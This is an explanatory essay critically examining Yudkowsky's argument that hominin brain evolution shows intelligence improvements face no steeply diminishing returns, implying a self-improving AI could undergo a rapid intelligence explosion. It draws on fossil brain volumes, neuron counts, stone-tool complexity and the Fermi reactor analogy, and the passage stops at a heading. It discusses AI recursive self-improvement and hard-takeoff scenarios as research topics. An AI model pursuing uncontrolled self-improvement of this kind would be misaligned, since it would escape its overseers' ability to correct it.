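# What the Pace of Human Brain Evolution Says About the Difficulty of Improving Intelligence

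## Background: human ancestors, natural selection and the intelligence explosion

The human brain is a little over three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and most of its growth came in the last three million years. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) treat that growth as evidence about how hard it is to make a mind smarter. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) argues that natural selection improved the minds of human ancestors at a steady or rising rate. He infers that improving a mind probably does not get sharply harder as the mind gets better, so an AI that can improve itself could do so at an accelerating rate.

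### Hominins and their brains

Hominins are the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees: living people, extinct humans such as the Neanderthals, and older relatives such as *Australopithecus*. Older books call this group "hominids", as does Yudkowsky. According to the Australian Museum, the term changed because taxonomists reclassified the apes. They used to give humans their own family, the Hominidae, but now put all the great apes in that family and use a smaller grouping, the Hominini, for the human branch. In recent journals, "hominid" can therefore refer to other great apes, such as orang-utans.

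The Australian Museum dates the first hominins to five to seven million years ago. Hominins formed more than one line of descent, and two or more species often lived at the same time. All of them except *Homo sapiens* died out.

Brains rot, so researchers estimate their size from the volume inside fossil braincases (the endocranial volume), which is close to the size of the brain. They make a cast of the inside of the skull and measure how much water it displaces, or they take the volume from a CT scan. Most skulls need some reconstruction first, so the measurements are less certain than they look. For the Ngawi braincase from Java, water displacement gave 870 cubic centimetres and the scan gave 959.

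Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, list the averages below. The dates, all approximate, also come from their paper.

| Species | When it lived | Mean volume (cm³) | Range (cm³) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 405 | | |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago | 446 | 387–550 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | over 2 to 1.5 million years ago | 609 | 509–687 | 6 |
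| *Homo ergaster* (East Africa) | under 2 to 1.5 million years ago | 825 | 750–900 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3 million to 110,000 years ago | 959 | 780–1,225 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000 to 200,000 years ago | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 (perhaps earlier) to 40,000 years ago | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, late Ice Age | species began about 230,000 years ago | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 | 29 |
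| *Homo sapiens*, living | today | 1,330 | 1,250–1,730 | over 500 |

Some of these averages are based on only four skulls. Researchers also dispute the boundaries between species, especially among the early members of our genus, *Homo*. Many count the East African *Homo ergaster* fossils as early *Homo erectus*, and Tattersall and colleagues doubt that *Homo habilis* belongs in *Homo* at all. Not all hominins evolved larger brains. *Homo naledi*, which lived around 300,000 years ago, had a brain of about 512 cubic centimetres, and *Homo floresiensis*, which lived around 100,000 years ago, had a brain of 426 cubic centimetres, barely larger than a chimpanzee's.

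The last rows of the table show that brain size did not increase steadily up to the present. Neanderthal brains were nearly as large as those of the *Homo sapiens* who outlived them, and living people have smaller brains than their Ice Age ancestors. Tattersall and colleagues report a drop of 12.7 percent, but their figures imply a drop of 11.3 percent relative to the earlier average.

Larger animals tend to have larger brains, so biologists often prefer relative brain size, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body mass. They call an increase in relative brain size over time encephalization. Relative brain size is hard to estimate for fossils, because a skull is often found without enough of the skeleton to estimate body mass. *Australopithecus* probably weighed about as much as a chimpanzee, so its slightly larger brain was also slightly larger relative to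 its body.

### How natural selection works

Individuals in a species differ, and offspring inherit many of the differences through their parents' genes. Some of these differences affect how many offspring an individual raises. Natural selection is the process by which gene variants that raise this number become more common from one generation to the next, and variants that lower it become rarer. An individual's fitness is its expected reproductive success, usually relative to the rest of the population. If the average fitness is 1, individuals with a fitness of 1.03 leave three percent more offspring than average.

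Selection pressure on a trait is how strongly differences in that trait affect reproductive success in a given generation. A trait can be vital and still be under very little pressure. If everyone sees well enough to find food, differences in eyesight will not affect who has more children.

Cumulative selection is the total selection pressure over many generations. A pressure that lasts ten thousand generations adds up to the same total as one ten times as strong that lasts a thousand. Elapsed time is therefore a poor measure of cumulative selection unless the pressure stayed constant. Yudkowsky's argument is about cumulative selection, but fossil dates show only how much time passed.

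A new gene variant begins as a mutation in one individual. It reaches fixation when every member of the population carries it. Most mutations never do, including most of the helpful ones. In the first few generations only a handful of individuals carry the new variant, and they may die or fail to breed for reasons unrelated to it. Variants with smaller benefits are more likely to be lost.

Selection also favors a variant only for its effect on the individuals who currently carry it, not for its possible use in some future design. Yudkowsky describes a variant B that helps only individuals who already have variant A. Until A is common, B does almost no good and does not spread. A variant C that depends on both cannot spread until both are common. Complex organs therefore evolve through a sequence of steps that build on earlier ones, even though many unrelated improvements can spread through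 a population at the same time.

Natural selection rarely produces some good designs because the halfway versions are useless. Yudkowsky's example is the freely turning wheel, which is very efficient but has evolved only a handful of times, including in ATP synthase, an enzyme in living cells. A human engineer can picture the whole wheel before making any part of it.

### Good's intelligence explosion

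I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the classic account of how machine intelligence might grow far beyond our own. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He still favored building an ultraintelligent machine, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

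Good's premises alone do not guarantee an intelligence explosion, though he thought one would follow "unquestionably". Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is better by some amount, and each later improvement is half the one before. Every machine then designs a better one, as Good said, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first improvement.

Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Whether anything like this holds is a quantitative question, and Yudkowsky wrote his report because he thought hardly anyone had tried to treat it as one.

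Yudkowsky uses the term "cognitive reinvestment" for using gains in intelligence to produce further gains. An AI might do this by obtaining more computers, running on faster ones, or rewriting its own algorithms. People have long reinvested the products of their thinking in a looser sense. Farming produced surpluses that fed cities, and cities could support people who did nothing but study. But Yudkowsky points out that nobody could use any of these products to get a larger brain or faster neurons.

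He distinguishes the intelligence explosion from an economic boom for the same reason. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human minds, and found that it would double in size every few months, but no one in the model is smarter than the people alive today.

### The reactor comparison

Yudkowsky uses the first human-made nuclear chain reaction to distinguish the possible outcomes. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago stacked bricks of uranium and graphite into a large pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If *k* is 0.9, a hundred neutrons lead to 90, then 81, then about 73, and the total never exceeds a thousand. If *k* is 1.1, they lead to 110, then 121, then about 133,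 and the growth continues until something stops it.

As Fermi's team drew a control rod out of the pile in stages, the neutron level rose each time and then settled on a new plateau. After they pulled the rod out another twelve inches, the level kept rising, doubling every two minutes until they shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later. The pile was then barely past the threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction, with *k* at 1.0006.

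The reaction grew slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of the products of earlier fissions. Counting only the "prompt" neutrons, which emerge at once, *k* was 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed at which a chain reaction grows therefore depends on the length of each round as well as on *k*. Yudkowsky applies this point to machines, arguing that an AI that can rewrite its own software gets its returns far sooner than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

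He then matches an outcome to each range of *k*. If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for this outcome is that most hard problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so *w* units of work return only about log(*w*). Reinvesting that return gives log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is barely more. With natural logarithms and a *w* of one million, the first return is about 13.8 units, and reinvesting them raises the return by roughly one part in a million. In such a world, engineers might build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that it was not worth the cost.

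A *k* slightly above 1 gives an "intelligence combustion". The world economy, full of clever people who reinvest what they earn, has grown roughly exponentially for decades. On this view, AI gradually speeds up that growth, and no single machine contributes more than a small fraction of the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. Growth would still be very fast, since Hanson predicts an economy that doubles in between a month and a year, but people would have some chance to react.

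If prompt *k* is far above 1, the "intelligence explosion" follows, and an AI quickly goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers call this transition the takeoff, and they call a very fast one a "hard takeoff" or, less formally, "FOOM".

Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy. One difference is that an AI might well work around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not rearrange themselves to get around a control rod. The more serious difference is that nobody has a theory of minds comparable to Fermi's understanding of neutrons, which let him calculate, before his team finished stacking, that the pile would reach *k* = 1 between layers 56 and 57. An estimate of *k* for a self-improving AI therefore has to rest on indirect evidence, and Yudkowsky looks for some of it in hominin evolution.

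### From the 2008 debate to the 2013 report

He had first tried out the idea in a debate with Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University. In November and December 2008, they argued in a long series of blog posts about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts as a book.

On 23 November Yudkowsky posted "Surprised by Brains", an imaginary dialogue between two observers who have watched the whole history of the universe and are now looking at the first humans. One, a sceptic, insists that brains must run into diminishing returns, with each unit of effort adding less ability than the last. The other asks why brains have then kept getting larger. The sceptic attributes this to sexual selection (competition for mates), and they don't discuss it further.

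The reactor comparison followed a day later. In early December, Yudkowsky made the claim himself in a post called "Hard Takeoff", writing that constant selection pressure on hominid genes had produced improvements in brains that were "roughly, linear or accelerating".

Hanson's reply to the dialogue was about how innovations spread and did not discuss brain growth. He wrote that chimpanzees could not acquire a useful gene from early humans, whereas people copy one another's inventions all the time. He asked what would stop other AIs from copying the first one to make an advance.

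In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky asked both sides to write down the return curves they assumed, which relate effort put in to cognitive ability gained, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. His first reason for expecting large returns is hominin evolution. He sees no sign that each successive improvement to the hominin brain took evolution ten times as long as the last, though he grants that this is hard to quantify. He also concedes, as he did not in "Hard Takeoff", that the selection pressure on hominin intelligence probably rose over time.

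## The argument, premise by premise

At its simplest, the argument fits into one sentence. If steady natural selection got significant gains out of improving hominin intelligence, Yudkowsky writes, then researchers who get smarter at optimizing themselves "ought to go FOOM". He calls this the "naive" view and thinks it holds up under closer analysis. The closer analysis takes six steps, which he does not number himself:

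1. Hominin cognition improved at a steady or rising pace.
2. Selection pressure on cognition did not rise so steeply that it could have kept up this pace while returns fell sharply.
3. So the cognitive gain per unit of cumulative selection did not fall steeply.
4. The gain came from better cognitive design, and not merely from cheaper energy or from culture.
5. Engineers who try to improve a mind face a return curve no worse in shape than evolution's.
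6. An AI can use its own intelligence to move along that curve.

If all six steps hold, an AI good enough to make useful changes to itself should improve at an accelerating rate. Only step 3 follows from the steps before it, so the other five need their own evidence.

### Diminishing, linear and increasing returns

A return curve gives the cognitive ability, *A*, that results from a total amount of selection, *S*. Returns are linear if each additional unit of *S* adds the same amount to *A*, diminishing if each unit adds less than the one before, and increasing if each adds more.

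The same curve also shows how much selection each equal step in ability requires. With diminishing returns, each step requires more than the last. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for four steps.

| Return curve | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 34 |
| Linear | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Mildly diminishing | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 52 |
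| Strongly diminishing | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,110 |

Forty units of selection are enough for all four steps if returns are linear, but only for the first step and part of the second if returns are strongly diminishing.

Yudkowsky is arguing against the bottom row of the table. Mildly diminishing returns are much harder to exclude. Under them, the fourth step requires 1.6 times as much input as the first, and no measure of extinct hominins' cognition is precise enough to distinguish that from no increase at all. All of these definitions also assume a scale that divides ability into equal steps, and nobody has such a scale for *Australopithecus*.

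### Gain per year, per unit of selection and per unit of thought

Dated fossils show, at best, the gain per year. The argument depends on the gain per unit of selection, which is the gain per year divided by the amount of selection per year.

A forecast about AI needs a different quantity, the gain per unit of the mind's own work. Hominin history has no data on this, because no hominin ever redesigned its brain. *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky's post from the 2008 debate, uses a bond to show why it matters. An owner who spends the interest has received *y* = *mt* after *t* years, where *m* is the yearly payment, so the total grows linearly. An owner who uses the interest to buy more bonds gets d*y*/d*t* = *my*, where *m* is now the interest rate, so the holding grows exponentially, as *e*^(*mt*). At ten percent a year, a 100-dollar bond pays the first owner 500 dollars over fifty years, while the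 second owner, reinvesting once a year, ends up with about 11,700 dollars.

The bond is no better in the second case. By the same reasoning, linear returns under natural selection could become exponential growth if a mind's own ability determined how fast it improved itself. Yudkowsky calls this step "folding in" the curve.

### The *Homo erectus* comparison

The shortest argument for a steady pace compares two periods of evolution. Yudkowsky puts the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* at 3.2 million years and the time from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* at 1.8 million. If the second period had been ten times as long as the first, it would have lasted 32 million years.

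His dates begin five million years ago. If we begin instead with the oldest *Australopithecus afarensis* in the table of species above, the two periods last about 1.9 and 1.8 million years, which is still far from a tenfold difference.

Yudkowsky calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified" in a footnote and himself objects that the three named fossils may not mark equal steps in cognition. The step up to *Homo erectus* might have been ten times larger than the one after it. On his dates, improvement would then have been about 5.6 times as fast before *Homo erectus* as after it. With constant selection pressure, that would be a clear case of diminishing returns.

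He admits that his reply is hand-waving. Throat shapes (which bear on speech), preserved tools and campfires "just sort of look linear" to him, or a little better than linear, and so does a chart of brain size against time. He concedes that getting from bigger brains to better brain algorithms takes several inferences. He also argues that if returns were diminishing, other species should have nearly caught up.

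This is weak support for a steady pace, but somewhat stronger evidence against the tenfold gap. By the averages given earlier, brain volume rose by 379 cubic centimetres from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo ergaster*, and by another 505 from *Homo ergaster* to living people. Anyone who thinks the earlier cognitive improvement was ten times the later one has to explain why the larger increase in volume brought only a tenth of the improvement. There might be an explanation, since brain volume is a poor measure of cognition.

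### What Yudkowsky concedes about selection

Summaries tend to overstate the argument. *What role should evolutionary analogies play in understanding AI takeoff speeds?* (2021), a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the basic argument as the claim that evolution caused "discontinuous progress" in intelligence. It adds that, for Yudkowsky, investment in cognition "leads to increased marginal returns in fitness". A reader could easily conclude that selection stayed constant while its returns rose.

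Yudkowsky says that selection pressure on hominin brains "almost certainly" increased, perhaps by a lot. He reasons that the more hominins did with their brains, the more their competition with one another depended on brains rather than on traits like armor plating. He takes seriously even a thousandfold increase since *Homo erectus*. With that much selection, the last 1.8 million years could count for as much as all the brain evolution since the first multicellular life.

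He acknowledges that if selection pressure rose, the extra pressure could explain all of the apparent acceleration in brain size, even with strictly linear returns on selection. Increasing returns could also explain it, but he says the evidence does not allow a strong conclusion in their favor. He does assert that strongly diminishing returns fit the record badly. He also grants that runaway sexual selection could give a slightly cleverer individual far more offspring than the cleverness alone would. To the extent that this happened, he would lower his estimate of the gains that carry over to a machine.

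Yudkowsky caused some of the confusion himself. His defense of a fast takeoff begins by describing "a steady pressure from natural selection" and a "linear or moderately superlinear" curve relating selection pressure to the intelligence it produced. The concessions come about twenty-five pages later. In *Hard Takeoff* he had attributed any acceleration to existing adaptations making more new ones possible, which amounts to increasing returns.

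Another difficulty is that the report also discusses a different curve, the fitness returns on brain *size*, which did rise. When Yudkowsky announced the report online, he gave as a sample idea that growing brains are evidence of these increasing returns. On this view, better wiring made each extra bit of brain more useful to the animal. The amount of selection needed to find the next improvement in wiring is a separate quantity, and it could have been rising the whole time.

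He does treat evolution's own method as constant, since nothing as fundamental as the origin of sex changed it during mammalian history. This matters because an improving method could have kept up the pace even if the problem was getting harder.

### From hominin brains to machines

Even a perfectly measured return curve would be of little use for AI unless evolution was improving the design of minds. Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* lies in the brain's algorithms. Strong selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, he would expect the change to have taken much less time.

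He also argues from the energy that brains use. A better algorithm lets a smaller brain do the same work. If further thinking had brought hominins no further benefit, each such improvement should have shrunk their brains and saved energy. Brains grew instead, so both the extra thinking and the extra tissue must have been worth the energy.

Culture is the harder rival explanation for him to dismiss. He sets out at length the case that humans outdo chimpanzees mostly because there are more of us and we can share what we know. If that is right, much of the human advantage was a one-time gain from crossing a threshold, and a machine could not repeat it.

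He extends the argument to engineers on the grounds that they have foresight, which evolution lacks, and gives the wheel as an example of what foresight makes possible. He concludes that the engineers' difficulty curve should stay below evolution's.

But a curve can be lower everywhere and still have a different shape, as Yudkowsky says. Engineers might find everything up to *Homo erectus* vastly easier than evolution did and the rest only slightly easier, in which case they would experience a slowdown that evolution never had. He considers this improbable because no observation points to that particular irregularity. This argument from simplicity will not be very persuasive to readers who expect engineering and evolution to have little in common.

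The last step, in which the AI does the improving, holds only if the AI's changes are significant compared with what evolution achieved over very long periods. Yudkowsky expects an AI below that level to stall unless people keep helping it.

### What is left if a premise fails

If hominin cognition did not improve steadily, or if nobody can establish whether it did, the inference about returns on selection loses its main support. A more modest claim about hardware survives, because it depends only on the start and end points. Getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take a brain a hundred times larger. Yudkowsky uses this against the view that every equal gain in intelligence requires exponentially more computing power.

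If selection pressure rose steeply enough, returns could have fallen sharply while brains kept improving. Blind selection would still have turned an apelike mind into a human one in about five million years, but the change would have required much more selection than the dates suggest. Yudkowsky's fallback argument is that each helpful mutation still needed enough of an advantage to spread through the population, which sets a minimum return on single mutations.

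If evolution faced steeply diminishing returns, we would lose this evidence for a fast takeoff, but that would not show that one is impossible. Yudkowsky has other grounds for expecting one, including psychological research that he thinks shows human thinking is poorly designed. He points out that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. If the mind has so much room for improvement, engineers might find good changes that natural selection could not reach.

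If culture accounts for most of the gain, hominin history mainly shows what happens when a species first learns to pool its knowledge. People already do this, so an AI they build may not make a comparable jump. If the gain came mostly from easier access to energy, the history shows instead that larger brains were worth having once hominins could fuel them. An AI with access to more computers might benefit in the same way, but that would not show how hard it is to find better algorithms.

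If the return curve has a different shape for engineers than for evolution, the conclusions about hominins would still hold for biology but would have little bearing on machines. And if AI cannot take over the work of improving itself, progress could be limited to the speed of human research even on a gentle curve. AI would then keep getting better without an intelligence explosion.

Even if every premise holds, the argument does not establish how fast ability would grow. A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that the *m* in the bond equation can take any value, with no natural line between fast and slow. Growth is exponential whether *m* is 0.02 per year, which doubles ability about every 35 years, or 2 per year, which doubles it about every four months. The fossil record provides no estimate of *m* for a machine.

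## What should count as a gain in intelligence?

Step 1 of Yudkowsky's argument is that hominin cognition improved at a steady or rising rate. Checking this requires choosing something to measure. Researchers usually choose brain size, because they can estimate it from surviving skulls. They can also estimate neuron numbers or look at what hominins made and did, but the timing of the big gains differs between these measures. Even with brain size alone, whether progress was steady depends on the scale used.

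### One trend on three scales

Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils and fitted a curve to it. The curve gives a brain volume of 1,412 × *e*^(−0.416*t*) cubic centimetres at *t* million years before the present, which is 373 cubic centimetres 3.2 million years ago, 726 at 1.6 million and 1,412 today. On this curve, the brain grew by the same factor, about 1.95, in each half of the period, but it gained 353 cubic centimetres in the first half and 686 in the second.

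We need a rule to convert volume into ability. The table applies three invented rules to the same trend: ability rises in proportion to volume, ability rises by one point with each doubling of volume, and the time needed to solve a fixed problem falls in proportion to volume.

| | 3.2 million years ago | 1.6 million years ago | Today | Earlier gain | Later gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain volume (cm³) | 373 | 726 | 1,412 | 353 | 686 |
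| Ability in proportion to volume | 1.00 | 1.95 | 3.79 | 0.95 | 1.84 |
| Ability in doublings of volume | 0 | 0.96 | 1.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Minutes to solve a fixed problem | 100 | 51 | 26 | 49 saved | 25 saved |

Progress speeds up if we measure intelligence in proportion to brain volume, stays steady if we count doublings of volume, and slows down if we count minutes saved. So if selection pressure was constant, the same skulls are evidence of increasing, linear or diminishing returns, depending on which measure we use.

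Even a tenfold slowdown, the pattern that Yudkowsky argues against, can result from how gains are measured. Suppose the time needed to solve the problem had dropped from 100 minutes to 10 and then to 1. The first improvement saved 90 minutes and the second only 9, but each made the solver ten times faster, so progress measured by speed was steady.

The doublings row shows even growth partly because Gingerich fitted a straight line to the logarithm of volume. He found that the actual growth came in phases, with long pauses between them.

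The logarithmic rule weakens Yudkowsky's point that brain growth of only about fourfold counts against exponential hardware requirements. In the doublings row, hardware requirements are exponential because each additional point requires doubling the brain's size, and the whole history from *Australopithecus* to us comes to less than two points. The fourfold figure rules out exponential requirements only if the gap between *Australopithecus* and us is many points. That may well be true, but skull measurements can't establish it.

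### Does a bigger brain mean a cleverer one?

Among living people, brain size is weakly correlated with intelligence. In 2013 Yudkowsky put the correlation between brain size and IQ at around 0.3, and warned that childhood nutrition or resistance to parasites might affect both. Later estimates are mostly a little lower. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and got 0.24. They then repeated the analysis under many defensible choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. The most extreme choices gave 0.10 and 0.37, and three quarters of the reasonable ones gave 0.26 or less. Estimates have fallen considerably since the first study to use brain scans, which reported 0.51, and Pietschnig and colleagues think selective publication still inflates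 them somewhat. The review *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 in a single sample of 18,426 people from the UK Biobank, which avoids the problem of mixing different studies.

A correlation of 0.24 means that brain size accounts for about six percent of the variation in scores. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average would score about 3.6 points above average.

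This carries over badly to fossils. Gingerich's trend covers a rise of about 13.3 standard deviations in brain size. At 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation, that is 48 points, which would put *Australopithecus* at 52. Living people with scores in the low fifties can generally talk, and hardly anyone believes that *Australopithecus* could hold a conversation. Something other than size may have changed, such as the way the brain processes information, as Yudkowsky believes. Or a correlation within one species may be a poor guide to differences between species. A comparison among living people hints at this second explanation. According to the same review, men and women differ substantially in average brain size but hardly or not at all in average intelligence. The calculation doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether both are.

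Neanderthals are also a problem for using brain size as a measure of intelligence, because their brains were larger on average than those of living people. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that very recent evolution has not strongly selected for larger brains. He adds in a footnote that brains may have started to shrink as they became more efficient, with no loss of intelligence. Tattersall and colleagues go further; they think that modern human thinking, which they link to the invention of language, was a departure from the trend towards larger brains rather than its high point. If they are right, ability has recently increased while brains have become smaller.

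Some late species of *Homo* had small brains. Gingerich's line gives about 1,250 cubic centimetres for 300,000 years ago, when *Homo naledi* had well under half of that. It gives about 1,350 for 100,000 years ago, when *Homo floresiensis* had less than a third of that. The line reaches the volume of *Homo floresiensis* almost 2.9 million years ago, so by volume alone the species would rank with *Australopithecus* in intelligence. It may have been no more intelligent than that, although archaeologists attribute stone tools to it. Gingerich treats both species as outliers, separate from the broad lineage that led to us. That is reasonable for tracing our ancestry, but it means that the rising line describes a lineage that researchers selected because it ended with large brains.

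Behaviour could also change without the brain growing. Tattersall and colleagues call the making of the first stone tools arguably the most consequential cognitive innovation in human evolution. They attribute it to one or more australopiths (*Australopithecus* and its close relatives) before about 2.8 million years ago, and find no increase in australopith brain size at that time or later. *Australopithecus garhi*, which lived 2.5 million years ago and may have cut meat from bones, had a brain of 450 cubic centimetres, almost exactly the average for the older *Australopithecus afarensis*.

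Relative brain size deals with one of these problems. *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* had small bodies, so their brains look less tiny relative to their bodies. But to calculate relative brain size, researchers have to choose a curve that gives the expected brain size for each body mass. If brain size scales with the two-thirds power of body mass, an animal twice as heavy should have a brain 59 percent larger. With the three-quarters power, the figure is 68 percent. Relative brain size also rises when a lineage becomes lighter and its brain size stays the same.

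### Counting neurons

The neuroanatomist Suzana Herculano-Houzel would rather count neurons. She explained her method to Muehlhauser (2014) in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, an interview for MIRI. Her laboratory turns preserved brain tissue into a soup of known volume, stains the cell nuclei and counts them under a microscope. Each cell has exactly one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells. She puts the human average at 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the data do not justify such an exact figure and that estimates range from 61 to 99 billion.

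In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) describes the human brain as "A Linearly Scaled-up Primate Brain". Primates fit more neurons into a given volume of brain than other mammals do, and the human brain has about as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. The human cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, makes up over 80 percent of the brain's mass but holds only about a fifth of its neurons, much as in other mammals. Humans stand out for their total number of neurons, which is roughly three times that of gorillas and orangutans, according to the review *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity of the human brain*.

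The finding that a human brain is a scaled-up primate brain leaves room for large changes in algorithms, though it seems to count against Yudkowsky's view that better algorithms, rather than extra hardware, explain most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and us. "Scaled-up" refers to the number of cells in each gram of tissue, not to how those cells connect. Muehlhauser put a related objection to Herculano-Houzel. Jeroen Smaers and Christophe Soligo had analysed differences in the structure of primate brains and found that only 25.8 percent of the variation closely followed brain size. Herculano-Houzel saw no conflict, because her claim concerns how many neurons a brain part of a given size contains, and some parts can still grow much faster than others.

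She also tested neuron counts on the African elephant, whose brain is about three times as heavy as ours. It has three times as many neurons, though she had predicted that it would have fewer than ours. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion, with 97.5 percent of them in the cerebellum, a region involved in controlling movement. She suspects that the elephant needs them to control its trunk. The elephant's cortex is twice the size of ours but has only a third as many neurons.

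Herculano-Houzel concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex limits cognition, and thought that the limit probably lies in its associative areas. This is plausible, but she narrowed the measure after the original prediction failed for the elephant, so the elephant can't also count as a successful test of the narrower measure.

No neurons survive from extinct hominins, so we can only estimate their number by assuming that the primate ratio of neurons to brain volume held and multiplying by volume. With 86 billion neurons at the end of Gingerich's line, that gives about 44 billion 1.6 million years ago and 23 billion 3.2 million years ago. These estimates are proportional to volume, so using them instead of volume doesn't change the relative rate of growth.

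### What stone tools add

Tools are at least evidence of something hominins could do. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, used 62 toolmaking sequences to measure how complicated toolmaking was over almost the whole archaeological record. Their unit is the "procedural unit", a distinct technique such as rotating the stone, heating it to make it flake better or striking it with a soft hammer. Paige and Perreault (2023), in *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, list 33 of these techniques and explain how they went through published site reports and marked each technique as present or absent according to a written codebook.

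They also needed a baseline for how complicated toolmaking can get without cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge over generations. They based it on the tools of chimpanzees and other living primates, and on experiments in which beginners worked stone or researchers knocked off flakes at random. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) puts the baseline at one to six procedural units.

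Until 1.8 million years ago, hominin toolmaking was well inside that range, at two to four units according to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million years*. ASU News reports four to seven units from then until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 after that. The tools were significantly more complex than the baseline only in the last of these periods.

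By this measure, progress accelerated even on a logarithmic scale. The maximum rose from four to seven, a factor of 1.75, and then from seven to 18, a factor of almost 2.6. Some of this acceleration may come from sampling, because most sites in the dataset date from the last few thousand years and larger samples tend to have higher maximums. The dataset also runs into the nineteenth century, so its last period includes a long time when tools changed but brains did not grow. Paige and Perreault add that rare techniques may turn up only at sites with many artefacts, and that archaeologists write more about handaxes than about crude pebble tools from the same site.

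Different measures of complexity can rank the same toolmaking traditions differently. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* compares chimpanzee tool use with the Oldowan, the early tradition of simple flaked stone tools, and the later Acheulean, known for its handaxes. The Acheulean sequences were more deeply nested, with more steps inside other steps, but the Oldowan sequences each had more rules.

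A deeper problem with using tools to measure intelligence is that they reflect what a group knows as well as how able its members are. Some of the toolmakers in Paige and Perreault's baseline were living people, with brains as large as anyone's, yet no baseline technology went beyond six procedural units. So a sequence of 18 units doesn't measure the ability of the person who carried it out, since most of it came from other people. Likewise, a hominin who made two-step tools might have been able to learn to make much harder ones with a teacher.

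We can't give culture all the credit either. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, experiments indicate that many late Acheulean tools would be difficult or impossible to learn to make alone or by simple observation. *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying* points out that living people need long practice to master making them, even with explicit teaching. Such a tool is evidence both that somebody had the knowledge and that somebody else had a brain able to learn it, and we have no way to separate the two contributions.

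### Behaviour, offspring and dominance

The range of things a species can do is perhaps closest to what Yudkowsky has in mind. He prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, who can't represent the number thirty-seven at all. The archaeological record for the Middle Pleistocene, which began nearly 800,000 years ago, shows a wider range of behaviour than before. ASU News lists regular use of fire, hearths, log structures and stone blades fixed to handles. But archaeologists can count only what lasts, and wood and hides mostly rot. One discovery can also make many new activities possible without any change in the brain. A group that learns to control fire can cook, keep warm and stay up after dark.

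Reproductive success is not a useful measure of gains in intelligence, even though natural selection acts on it. Fitness is measured relative to the rest of the population, so its average is 1 in every generation, whether the population consists of *Australopithecus* or modern humans.

Comparing individuals doesn't help much either. Yudkowsky distinguishes how much a larger brain improves thinking from how much better thinking increases the number of offspring, and notes that John von Neumann had only one child. He also imagines hunters who are already smart enough to outwit a deer. Becoming smarter would not help them catch more deer, so their intelligence could rise a lot without affecting how many children they raised.

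The human case is striking because we dominate other species to the point that we landed on the Moon and chimpanzees didn't. But there are also many more of us, and we communicate far better. We can't credit better brains with any part of the Moon landing that we attribute to numbers or writing. Yudkowsky compares this to an investment portfolio with a known total return, where the more the shares earned, the less the bonds can have earned. Dominance is also a poor measure of how large our lead is, because a small lead can be enough to win everything.

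### The measure a forecast about AI would need

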